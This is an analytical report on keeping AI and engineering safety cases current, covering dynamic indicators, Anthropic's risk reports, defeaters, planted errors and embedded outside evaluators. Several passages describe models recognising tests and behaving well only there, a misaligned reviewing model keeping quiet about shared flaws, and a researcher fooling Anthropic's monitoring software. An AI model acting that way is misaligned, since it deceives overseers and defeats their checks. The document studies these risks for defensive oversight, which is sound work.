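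Lee and colleagues apply the idea to AI with a set of reusable templates. Their example safety case, for a conversational agent, has one module for the capabilities that testers keep discovering, one that compares the agent with a human help desk, and one for updates. The developer can revise each module separately while keeping its link to the overall claim. The update module's top claim is that the system "remains acceptably safe" after a particular update. To support this, the developer shows that it followed its change procedure, that the new version is not significantly worse than the old one on safety tests, and that the new version's safety measurements are within preset limits.

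Comparing each version only with the one before can hide a slow decline in safety. Suppose a model gives dangerous answers to 2% of 1,000 test requests, and each new version is half a percentage point worse. A rise from 2% to 2.5% in a test of that size could easily be chance, so every version passes. After six updates the rate is 5%, though no single comparison showed a statistically significant decline. A comparison with the original version would catch this, and so would the limits set in advance, as long as nobody moves them.

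The templates have had little testing on this point. Lee and colleagues tried them on a government system for scoring tenders, in which an AI model replaced one of two human reviewers. In 200 synthetic cases, the human and the model were inconsistent 2.8% of the time, versus 3.0% for two humans. This result supports a claim that the new process is no worse than the old one, but the trial didn't use the template for updates.

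Modules typically fail because of an interaction that nobody wrote down. If whoever wrote the battery module didn't think to include power consumption, new dosing software can drain the battery without breaking any stated condition. The Nimrod's fuel valve and hot-air duct would probably have been in different modules, and both worked as designed. Ten modules form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, so a team is unlikely to examine every combination.

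The risk is greater for AI models because the modules of the argument don't correspond to separate parts of the model. Training a model to refuse fewer harmless questions might also change how it responds to requests about hacking, so the developer would need to rerun the hacking module's tests before it could safely leave that module unchanged.

### Letting measurements trigger a revision

In a dynamic safety case, the company links claims to measurements of the system in use, and revises the case when a measurement undermines a claim. Ewen Denney and Ganesh Pai, who work at NASA's Ames Research Center, developed the idea with Ibrahim Habli of York in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015). In NASA's *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases* (2020), Denney said people had unfairly criticised safety cases because of a perception that "you get it approved and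 then forget about it". Haddon-Cave made the same criticism in his twelfth fault, the case left on a shelf.

Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, explain how to build the link. An indicator combines a metric, a threshold for it, and an exposure, which is the amount of use over which to count. In their example, an aircraft steers itself on the ground with a camera and a neural network, and the metric is the number of times it leaves the side of the runway. They suppose that the highest acceptable risk is one such overrun per million taxi runs, so the indicator fails if there is more than one in a million runs.

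That indicator is nearly useless as a warning. At 1,000 runs a day, it would take almost three years to collect a million runs, and the software would have changed many times by then. So engineers also count the smaller failures that come before an overrun, such as the aircraft straying too far from the centreline.

Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023), in *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, give a rule for deciding when such a count should change the risk assessment. If the original assessment assumed *m* events in *N* runs, the probability of an event is *p* = *m*/*N*, and the number to expect in the next *k* runs is

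*t* = *kp*

If the engineers observe no more than *t* events, rounded to the nearest whole number, they change nothing. If they observe a larger number *x*, the new estimate is

*p*′ = (*m* + *x*) / (*N* + *k*)

Suppose the original assessment assumed that the aircraft would stray 10 times in 10,000 runs, or 0.1%, and suppose emergency braking then fails to prevent an overrun once in 2,000 times. The estimated risk of an overrun is 0.1% × 1/2,000, or 0.5 per million runs, which is half the acceptable level. The engineers expect the aircraft to stray twice in the next 2,000 runs. The numbers are invented, but the responses in the table come from Denney and colleagues.

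| Times the aircraft strays in 2,000 runs | New estimate of straying | Estimated overruns per million runs | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or fewer | 0.10% (unchanged) | 0.50 | None |
| 7 | 0.14% | 0.71 | Improve the protections or accept the risk |
| 15 | 0.21% | 1.04 | Treat the design as probably unsafe, reassess it and add protections |

The advantage over an ordinary re-issue is that the engineers have agreed in advance what result would make them act. Mowshowitz couldn't find such a threshold in Anthropic's biology tests.

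However, even if the original estimate was exactly right, the aircraft would stray more than twice in about a third of these periods by chance, so the rule would often raise false alarms. A company with hundreds of indicators like this would get so many that its staff might begin to close them without looking, which would be a new compliance ritual.

A larger problem is that the rule mixes old evidence with new. If the aircraft strayed seven times because of a software update, the current rate is 7 in 2,000, or 0.35%, and the risk of an overrun is 1.75 per million, well above the acceptable level. The table shows only 0.71 per million because the calculation includes 10,000 runs with the old software. The Nimrod's 30 years of service misled people in the same way. After a material change, the engineers would have to start a new count, which would leave them with very little data.

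A failed indicator also has to affect the claims above it. Denney and colleagues colour each claim green, orange or red according to how much confidence the data support. Under their strict rule, one red claim turns the claim above it red, while under a permissive rule this happens only if no other supporting claim is green. The permissive rule would suit protections that back each other up, but where the claims cover separate hazards, it could hide a serious one. Good evidence on infection, for example, doesn't make up for losing the evidence that the pump can't overdose a patient.

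### When the indicator looks fine and the claim is false

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, requires companies to use such indicators. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger et al., 2024) examines how the approach can fail. Under the standard, a failed indicator means that its claim is false, but a claim can also be false while its indicator looks fine. A safety case may also contain too many claims to monitor, and an indicator may fail too late to prevent an accident.

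An indicator can easily measure the wrong thing. The pump maker might count the overdoses that the software blocked, but that number could fall either because fewer overdoses were attempted or because the software had stopped recognising them. A developer that counts the harmful requests caught by an AI model's filter has the same problem, because the count leaves out requests that slip past the filter.

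Ratiu and colleagues propose a second layer of indicators to check the first. One would go off if an accident happened without any lower-level warning, and another if a high-level claim failed while all the indicators beneath it looked normal. Either would show the company that it had been monitoring the wrong things. But the first would go off only after somebody had been hurt, and the paper offers no data on how well either works.

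Monitoring is still useful against what Denney and Pai call practical drift, a gradual loss of safety that nobody intends. For instance, on a large, dry runway in clear weather, an airport might let the aircraft stray further from the centreline to handle more traffic. Nothing goes wrong, so people relax another protection. Denney and Pai compare this to driving at the speed of the surrounding traffic when everyone is over the limit. A new safety case for every release would not necessarily catch the drift, because people can change how they use a system without changing the system itself.

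Attacks on AI models can also improve while the model stays the same. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm if its safeguards failed. A paid red team keeps trying to get around the safeguards after the release. The developer records how long the team needs to get harmful requests answered, and uses a model of attackers' behaviour to convert that time into expected harm.

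When a forecast shows the estimated risk crossing a set limit within a month, the developer must strengthen the safeguards or restrict access before that happens. The forecast looks ahead because a repair takes time, and Clymer and colleagues say the month is an arbitrary stand-in for however long a developer would need. The forecast also depends on several claims that could be false, including that the red team is at least as capable as real attackers and that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. If either is false, the estimated risk can stay below the limit while the actual risk grows.

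Cârlan and colleagues also proposed applying dynamic safety cases to the most advanced models more generally, in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). Lee and colleagues build on such work by linking their templates to live measurements, but they also describe obstacles to using the approach at scale. Continuous monitoring can produce more evidence than people can handle, and updating an argument automatically when a model's behaviour changes takes complex computation. The field has no common standards for managing such evidence. Developers would also need tools, as well as agreement on which sources of live data to trust.

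Few organisations seem to have tried this so far. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and colleagues, 2025), a paper about robots that work alongside people, reports that practical applications of dynamic safety cases remain scarce, ten years after Denney, Pai and Habli proposed them.

### One report for all the models

A company that can't automate its safety case can instead write a thorough one at longer intervals. Anthropic has moved toward this in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks.

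Anthropic's original policy, from 2023, had the company evaluate its models every three months. In 2024 one round finished three days late. According to an October 2024 entry in the company's public log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), the delay led to better evaluations because staff had more time to refine how they drew out the model's abilities. The company extended the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026) adds in its list of changes that the three-month schedule had forced teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of more comprehensive testing and better methods.

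This is unusually direct evidence that a short interval can lower the quality of safety work at an AI developer. However, it comes from Anthropic's explanation of why it missed a deadline, and the company had an obvious interest in testing less often. Anthropic published no comparison of the results under the two schedules.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, introduced risk reports. In each one, Anthropic must describe the dangers it considered, the evidence about each model and the safeguards in place. It must also assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. System cards still accompany individual releases. According to a footnote in the policy, a developer might use a single analysis for a broad category of models and so avoid a new one for each release.

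Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. The table compares the rules on timing in the first and last of these versions:

| | Version 3.0 (February) | Version 3.4 (July) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk report due | Every 3 to 6 months | Every 3 to 6 months |
| Public models covered | All those available on the day of publication | All those available on a chosen date up to 30 days earlier |
| New public model needs its own analysis if | Anthropic determines that it is significantly more capable than any model in the latest risk report | Anthropic determines that it is significantly more capable than all models whose risks it has already analysed in public |
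| Internal model needs its own analysis | Within 30 days, if Anthropic determines that it could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models | Within 30 days, if Anthropic determines that its misalignment or automated-research risks could significantly exceed those of all models already analysed in public |

Anthropic introduced the earlier cut-off date so that staff wouldn't have to add very recent developments at short notice. It wants risk reports to be more thorough than system cards and to remain useful for several months. The earlier date is a sensible way to protect the writers' time, but it lengthens the longest possible delay before a risk report covers a new model. If a model comes out the day after the cut-off, the next report might appear 30 days later without covering it, and the one after that could take another six months, for a total delay of about seven months.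 Anthropic released at least eight major models in roughly that length of time in 2026.

This remedy typically falls short when a model is released long before the next report. The model's system card fills part of the gap, and so does the separate analysis if Anthropic considers the model significantly more capable. In the next risk report, Anthropic must also say whether its decisions to use internal models between reports still seem reasonable. This could help the company learn from a mistake, but only after it had used the model for some time.

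### Honest reports and weaker consequences

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, also supported the rewrite because he thought some of the old requirements were "distorting" Anthropic's safety efforts. Under the previous policy, the company might have had to pause development if it concluded that a model had crossed certain capability thresholds. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to find that the models fell short of those thresholds, though he didn't believe the company had made unreasonable decisions.

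Karnofsky objected more to what would follow from a finding than to how often Anthropic had to make one. A writer who has to reach a particular conclusion before the company can continue is in the position that worried Leveson. A risk report has no required conclusion. Its writer only has to say how high the risk is, which Karnofsky expected would make honesty easier.

It may well do so, but it also weakens the link between the document and the decision. If Anthropic can report a high risk and release the model anyway, even a candid report could have no effect on the release. Karnofsky described how periodic reports can still discourage bad decisions when nobody has the power to forbid them. After Anthropic published a report on its safeguards in 2025, staff who proposed weakening one would hear that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. Karnofsky also conceded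 that the policy's text does not force the reports to be good.

Williams and Freund gave their own views in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. They were negative about the new policy at first and became more positive as they studied it. They thought it better for the company to be honest about constraints than to keep promises it wouldn't follow in practice. They valued the risk reports for explaining decisions and for covering models that Anthropic uses only internally, which no other leading developer did in a structured way.

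They worried most that dropping the commitment to pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible alarm, and they didn't expect a report of high risk to have the same effect. They also pointed out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public version. The policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances.

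A company can't remove every deadline by changing its own policy, because governments set some of them. According to Williams and Freund, California's SB 53 requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a "Safety and Security Report". They think Anthropic's risk reports contain broadly the same information as both. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for its legal obligations, so the same staff may have to describe the same risks in several documents.

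Some legal deadlines run from an event instead of a fixed date. The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that large developers in New York will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once the act takes effect in January 2027, while California allows 15 days. Such an incident may also be a good reason to revise a safety case, though the report itself isn't a revision, as Anthropic's reassessment of alignment risk in September showed.

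### Who decides that a change is large enough?

All these remedies depend on someone deciding whether a change matters. Anthropic's policy leaves this decision to Anthropic, which has to "determine" that a new model is significantly more capable than earlier ones. The policy gives no number for "significantly". Anthropic also benefits from deciding that a model doesn't meet this threshold, because it can then release the model without the extra analysis.

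Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, collects similar criticisms of AI developers' policies from before Anthropic's rewrite. Many capability levels were defined so loosely that they might not work as triggers. OpenAI's framework, for instance, referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" with dangerous weapons, a phrase whose meaning reasonable people could disagree about. Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, wants standards bodies to list the smaller abilities a model would need before it could do something very dangerous. Developers would test for those abilities and prepare safety cases at set milestones in development and deployment.

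Such a list would leave less to the developer's judgement. The British government has recommended thresholds specific enough that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had reached one. Outsiders could then tell when a new analysis was due. But a precise test can still measure the wrong ability, and a standards body that takes years to agree on a list may fall behind the models.

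The point from which a developer measures change matters as much as the threshold for a new assessment. In 2024, Anthropic's policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. If a developer applied a threshold like this to each release separately, two successive increases of 3.9 times would both fall below it, although together they come to about 15 times. The developer would have to measure from the last full assessment to catch this.

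Anthropic's revised rule has a milder version of the same problem. In February the company had to compare a new model with those in the latest risk report, so small improvements would eventually add up to a significant one. Since May, a model whose risks Anthropic has analysed in a system card also counts as a point of comparison, which saves the company from repeating a recent analysis. But if every system card includes even a short risk analysis, the baseline rises with each release, and a long series of modest improvements might never require a separate analysis.

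A fixed deadline for review limits the damage. Anthropic's policy requires a new risk report within six months of the last one, however the company judges each model, and an offshore operator must review its whole case every five years, even if every change has been small. Government regulation sets the offshore deadline, but Anthropic's board can change the company's.

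## Can reviews be designed so that routine approval is harder?

Even a well-timed review of a safety case can end in routine approval. Engineers have tried to prevent this by changing what the writers must argue, making someone argue the opposite, and bringing in outsiders. Some of the oldest proposals come from the Nimrod inquiry.

### Risk cases

*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) calls safety cases invaluable and repeats the inquiry's recommendations for repairing them. The inquiry recommended that the Ministry of Defence rename them "risk cases", so that people would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. Each type of aircraft should have one concise risk case for its whole life, backed by a single register of risks. The regulator or the armed services should write it themselves, with a major role for the people who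 fly and repair the aircraft.

The new top claim matters more than the new name. John McDermid and Tim Kelly of the University of York had suggested that a case should argue that "the risks are controlled" and show where work is still needed. A writer who has to show that an insulin pump is safe must explain away an open hazard, but one who reports how well its risks are controlled can list the hazard. In the Nimrod's safety case, a list of unfinished work would have made the open hazards harder to overlook, although BAE might have hidden the list too.

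The advice to write safety cases in-house has some support from outside the military. At the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, a senior railway inspector said that using consultants to produce them was "completely ineffective". But QNX's engineers wrote their own safety cases and missed the same problems for years. AI developers already write their own documents, so this advice helps them little unless they have begun to leave the writing to a model. They have made less progress on brevity. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, for example, is 186 pages long.

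Feakins and colleagues write that the Ministry of Defence reviewed risk cases and rejected them. They don't give the ministry's reasons, and they cite only a report by the Health Foundation, a British charity, and Rae and Alexander's paper on probative blindness. Neither is a ministry document, so the claim lacks a first-hand source. It is consistent with the Military Aviation Authority's manual, which is still about "safety cases". Even if the ministry did reject risk cases, that wouldn't show that they fail, because nobody seems to have compared them with safety cases on the same equipment.

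### Arguing the other side

The term "risk case" has since returned in AI with another meaning. In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues suggested that reviewers look at risk cases alongside safety cases. Feakins and colleagues object that Haddon-Cave meant risk cases to replace safety cases. They are right about the history, but it may still be a good idea for reviewers to hear both sides.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby propose something similar in *Assurance 2.0*. A counter-case is an argument for the opposite conclusion, for example that the pump is dangerous. A defeater is a smaller challenge, a doubt about one step of the argument. Whoever has the doubt records it next to the claim it threatens, and the claim counts as unsupported until somebody answers the doubt with an argument and evidence. Others can challenge the answer in the same way. If nobody can answer the doubt, the team has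 to change the system, weaken the claim or openly accept the doubt as a remaining risk.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has numbered claims that lend themselves to this. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is unlikely, given the results of the alignment assessment. A simplified version might go like this:

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model has no severe hidden misalignment, because it behaved well in the alignment tests |
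| Defeater | The model can tell a test from real use, and behaves well only in tests |
| Evidence that would answer it | Researchers suppress the model's internal signs of recognising a test, rerun the tests and see the same good behaviour |
| If no such evidence exists | The test results give the claim little support, so the developer needs other evidence, tighter limits on the model's use, or a named person who accepts the doubt |

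Bloomfield and Rushby want evidence to discriminate between a claim and its opposite, and an example with invented numbers illustrates why. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the model is misaligned. An aligned model passes the tests 95% of the time, and a misaligned one that recognises them passes 80% of the time. A pass then lowers the chance of misalignment only from 5% to 4.2%. If the misaligned model couldn't recognise the tests and passed only 20% of the time, a pass would lower it to 1.1%. A pass looks the same in both situations, so the reader can tell which one applies only if the safety case answers the defeater that the model may recognise the tests.

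Anthropic does list among the report's limitations, on page 68, that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, but the claim this weakens starts on page 45. Recording the doubt beside the claim would also help the next writer see that the old answer came from tests on an earlier model and ask whether it still holds.

The best evidence that this works is still the experience of QNX's engineers and Leveson's missile defence analysts, and neither case had a comparison group. Defeaters can also become a ritual if the people writing the safety case have to supply them, because the easiest way to fill a quota is to invent doubts that are simple to dismiss. Somebody else should raise them, preferably somebody who gains nothing from the release.

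### Planting errors

A company can find out how much its reviewers miss by hiding errors in a safety case and counting how many they report. In a similar test of airport security in 2015, undercover agents tried to carry mock weapons and explosives through American checkpoints and succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts. Ordinary records could not have revealed this failure rate, because they include only the weapons that screeners find.

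The closest test on written arguments comes from medical publishing. Sara Schroter and colleagues (2008) inserted nine major errors into each of three papers and sent them to 607 *BMJ* reviewers. On average the reviewers found 2.6 of the nine in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training them made little difference. A paid safety team with several days should do better than these volunteers, who fitted the work around their jobs, but the result is a reason not to assume that careful experts find most serious errors.

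Planted errors can also give a rough estimate of how many real ones remain. If reviewers find *s* of the *S* planted errors and *n* real ones, then

estimated number of real errors = *nS*/*s*

For example, if reviewers find six of ten planted errors and nine real ones, the case probably contained about 15 real errors, six of which are still in it. This assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. QNX couldn't justify the same kind of assumption for the software faults it deliberately introduced. The estimate is also imprecise when few errors are planted. A team that catches 12 of 20 has a measured catch rate of 60%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 36% to 81%.

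It is less clear whether planted errors make reviewers more alert. Bursts of frequent targets helped in Wolfe's visual search experiments. Schroter's reviewers improved only slightly over three papers, but those papers weren't meant as practice.

Anthropic has allowed a test of this kind on a safeguard, its monitoring software. According to METR's June progress report (METR, 2026), a METR researcher spent weeks inside the company playing the part of a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled the software with modest effort. METR still thought current models would find this very hard, because monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the plan almost immediately. A company that plants errors in a safety case also needs someone outside the review to keep a list of the errors and remove them before the case goes into use.

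### Fresh reviewers and marked changes

Replacing reviewers regularly should stop them relying on their own past approvals. Short and colleagues' study of factory audits supports this weakly, since returning auditors reported slightly fewer violations. In financial auditing, however, Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy (2004) found that fraudulent accounts in the United States were more likely in the first three years after a company hired an audit firm, with no sign that they were more likely after many years. This may be because new auditors know less about the business, or because a company that is hiding something is more inclined to change auditors.

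Someone new to a complex AI model or a pump would have the same disadvantage. A team of four could replace one member every few months, keeping most of its knowledge while adding someone who has never approved the case. That seems sensible, but nobody has tested it on safety cases.

Reviewers can also start from the differences between two versions of a safety case, as programmers do with code. But a list of changed sentences shows only what the writers thought to change, so reviewers also need a list of changes to the system, made by somebody who didn't write the case. Suppose a developer lets a model browse the web but leaves the section on hidden instructions in outside material the same as last month. Comparing the two lists would show reviewers a change to the system with no matching change in the argument.

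This comparison takes little time and finds the kind of carried-forward text that does harm. But it can't find an error that was there from the start, so reviewers still need to reread the whole case now and then. All the experiments on this kind of comparison come from software, where reviewers often missed defects that involved several parts of the code.

### Models that look for defeaters

Language models can raise objections in minutes, so they could in principle keep up with any release schedule. The models in *LLMs as Judges* (2025) were unreliable reviewers of safety cases, but they are now old, and other research suggests that models have quickly become better at this task.

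In May 2025, Guijin Son and colleagues tested models on 83 scientific papers with errors serious enough to have prompted a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of the known errors, and only 6% of its objections matched one. In December, Federico Bianchi and colleagues ran a checker based on GPT-5 on published AI papers. Human experts reviewed 316 of the mistakes it reported and confirmed 263. The two tests are too different to compare directly. Bianchi and colleagues also looked for mistakes that a reader can verify, such as a wrong formula or a miscalculated table, which are easier to find than a hazard that nobody has written down.

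By 2026, safety case researchers had begun to study how software might grade machine-written defeaters, which are objections to a case's argument. Grading matters in practice because a model that produces 500 objections to each version of a case creates another pile of documents for tired reviewers to approve.

More seriously, the reviewing model may miss the same hazards as the writing model. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. If a model misses 10% of the hazards when it drafts a case, a reviewer with the same miss rate but independent errors would leave 1% of the hazards undetected. If the reviewer missed half of what the writer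 missed, 5% would remain.

In Anthropic's August risk report, Claude reviews the assessment of misalignment risk. The review may well have turned up useful objections. But if Claude models are misaligned in a way the assessment missed, the reviewer might share the problem and could even have a motive to keep quiet about it. A model from another company would be a better choice, and planting errors in the assessment would show how much each reviewer misses.

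### METR's verdict on the August risk report

Some AI safety documents already receive outside review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's opinion on the August report. The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

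Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low, as of July 2026. They agreed mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do that much harm, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. Examples left out of the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would expect.

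If Anthropic's methods might not detect a higher risk, a more dangerous set of models could have led to a similar report, at least on misalignment, as in a compliance ritual. The conclusion can still be correct, because limited capability is good evidence of low risk. But that evidence gets weaker as models become more capable, and the conclusion would then have to rely more on the rest of the argument, which METR doubts is strong enough to support it.

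It would be hard to call METR's review a formality. To their credit, METR published a harsh judgement on a company it works with closely, and Anthropic let it through with only minor changes of wording.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, has argued that outsiders see too little and arrive too late. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release, so testing only the final version can't catch them.

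In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that METR's team had started work by mid-October. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares three of the arrangements.

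| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Agreed parts of training, testing and internal use | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety case documents |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require some redactions | Public reports, with the right to explain the limits on the work | Transluce controls the text, but OpenAI can ask for redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |

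EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that METR's staff have company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't block their findings. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

OpenAI's terms are narrower than Altman's promise. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by Transluce, says that Transluce's access isn't comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access and will publish what OpenAI refused. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than the pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme and the choice of partners but thought OpenAI seemed to be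 retreating from its commitment.

Even when evaluators have the best access, the public doesn't get to see the evidence. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose the redactions and describe the kind of evidence that was missing. Readers therefore have a second opinion on Anthropic's conclusions but can't check the reasoning themselves.

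### Whether outside review can keep pace

External reviews have usually come late so far. The August risk report assessed the models of 15 July. METR's review of the misalignment section came out 97 days later, and its review of the section on automated research 113 days later. By then Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, and Fable 5.2 followed within the week. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the second of the two, agreed that the July models posed a low risk but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which would have been more useful to know in July.

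An earlier review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was low-risk partly because the public had used it for weeks without a major incident. This kind of evidence can't exist before a release, and like the Nimrod's 30 years of flying, it is poor evidence about rare failures.

METR has concluded that periodically assessing a whole company is more promising than reviewing each release. An embedded team can follow the work as it happens, which should shorten the delay, and it doesn't need to start over with each model. But METR now has people at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Transluce's six weeks are about as long as OpenAI sometimes takes to release its next version.

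### Who pays, and who has to listen

It is reasonable to worry about who pays the evaluator, since factory auditors found fewer problems when the factory paid them. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. But one of its evaluators is the consultancy Accenture, which had announced a partnership in December 2025 to bring Claude to corporate customers. That partnership gives Accenture an obvious reason to be lenient.

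Reviewers can also have personal ties to the companies they assess. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not one, because it has too few staff, no power that Anthropic couldn't take away, and close social links to the people it assesses. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges notes that an accountant in that position might have to withdraw from an audit. METR's October review is decent evidence that these ties haven't silenced it. Gyges's point about power is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors represent a government that can give orders.

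METR's criticism has led to changes in documents. In May, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report but found the supporting evidence inadequate. It expected Anthropic to update the public version. However, no published term requires Anthropic to delay or restrict a model because an evaluator objects. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Amodei defended dropping the company's commitment to pause, saying this was necessary for flexibility.

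One advantage of OpenAI's narrower programme is that Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes there directly. This committee can halt a model's release under commitments OpenAI made to Delaware's attorney general in 2025. However, the committee doesn't have to act on Transluce's findings, and the pilot was due to begin only in early December 2026.
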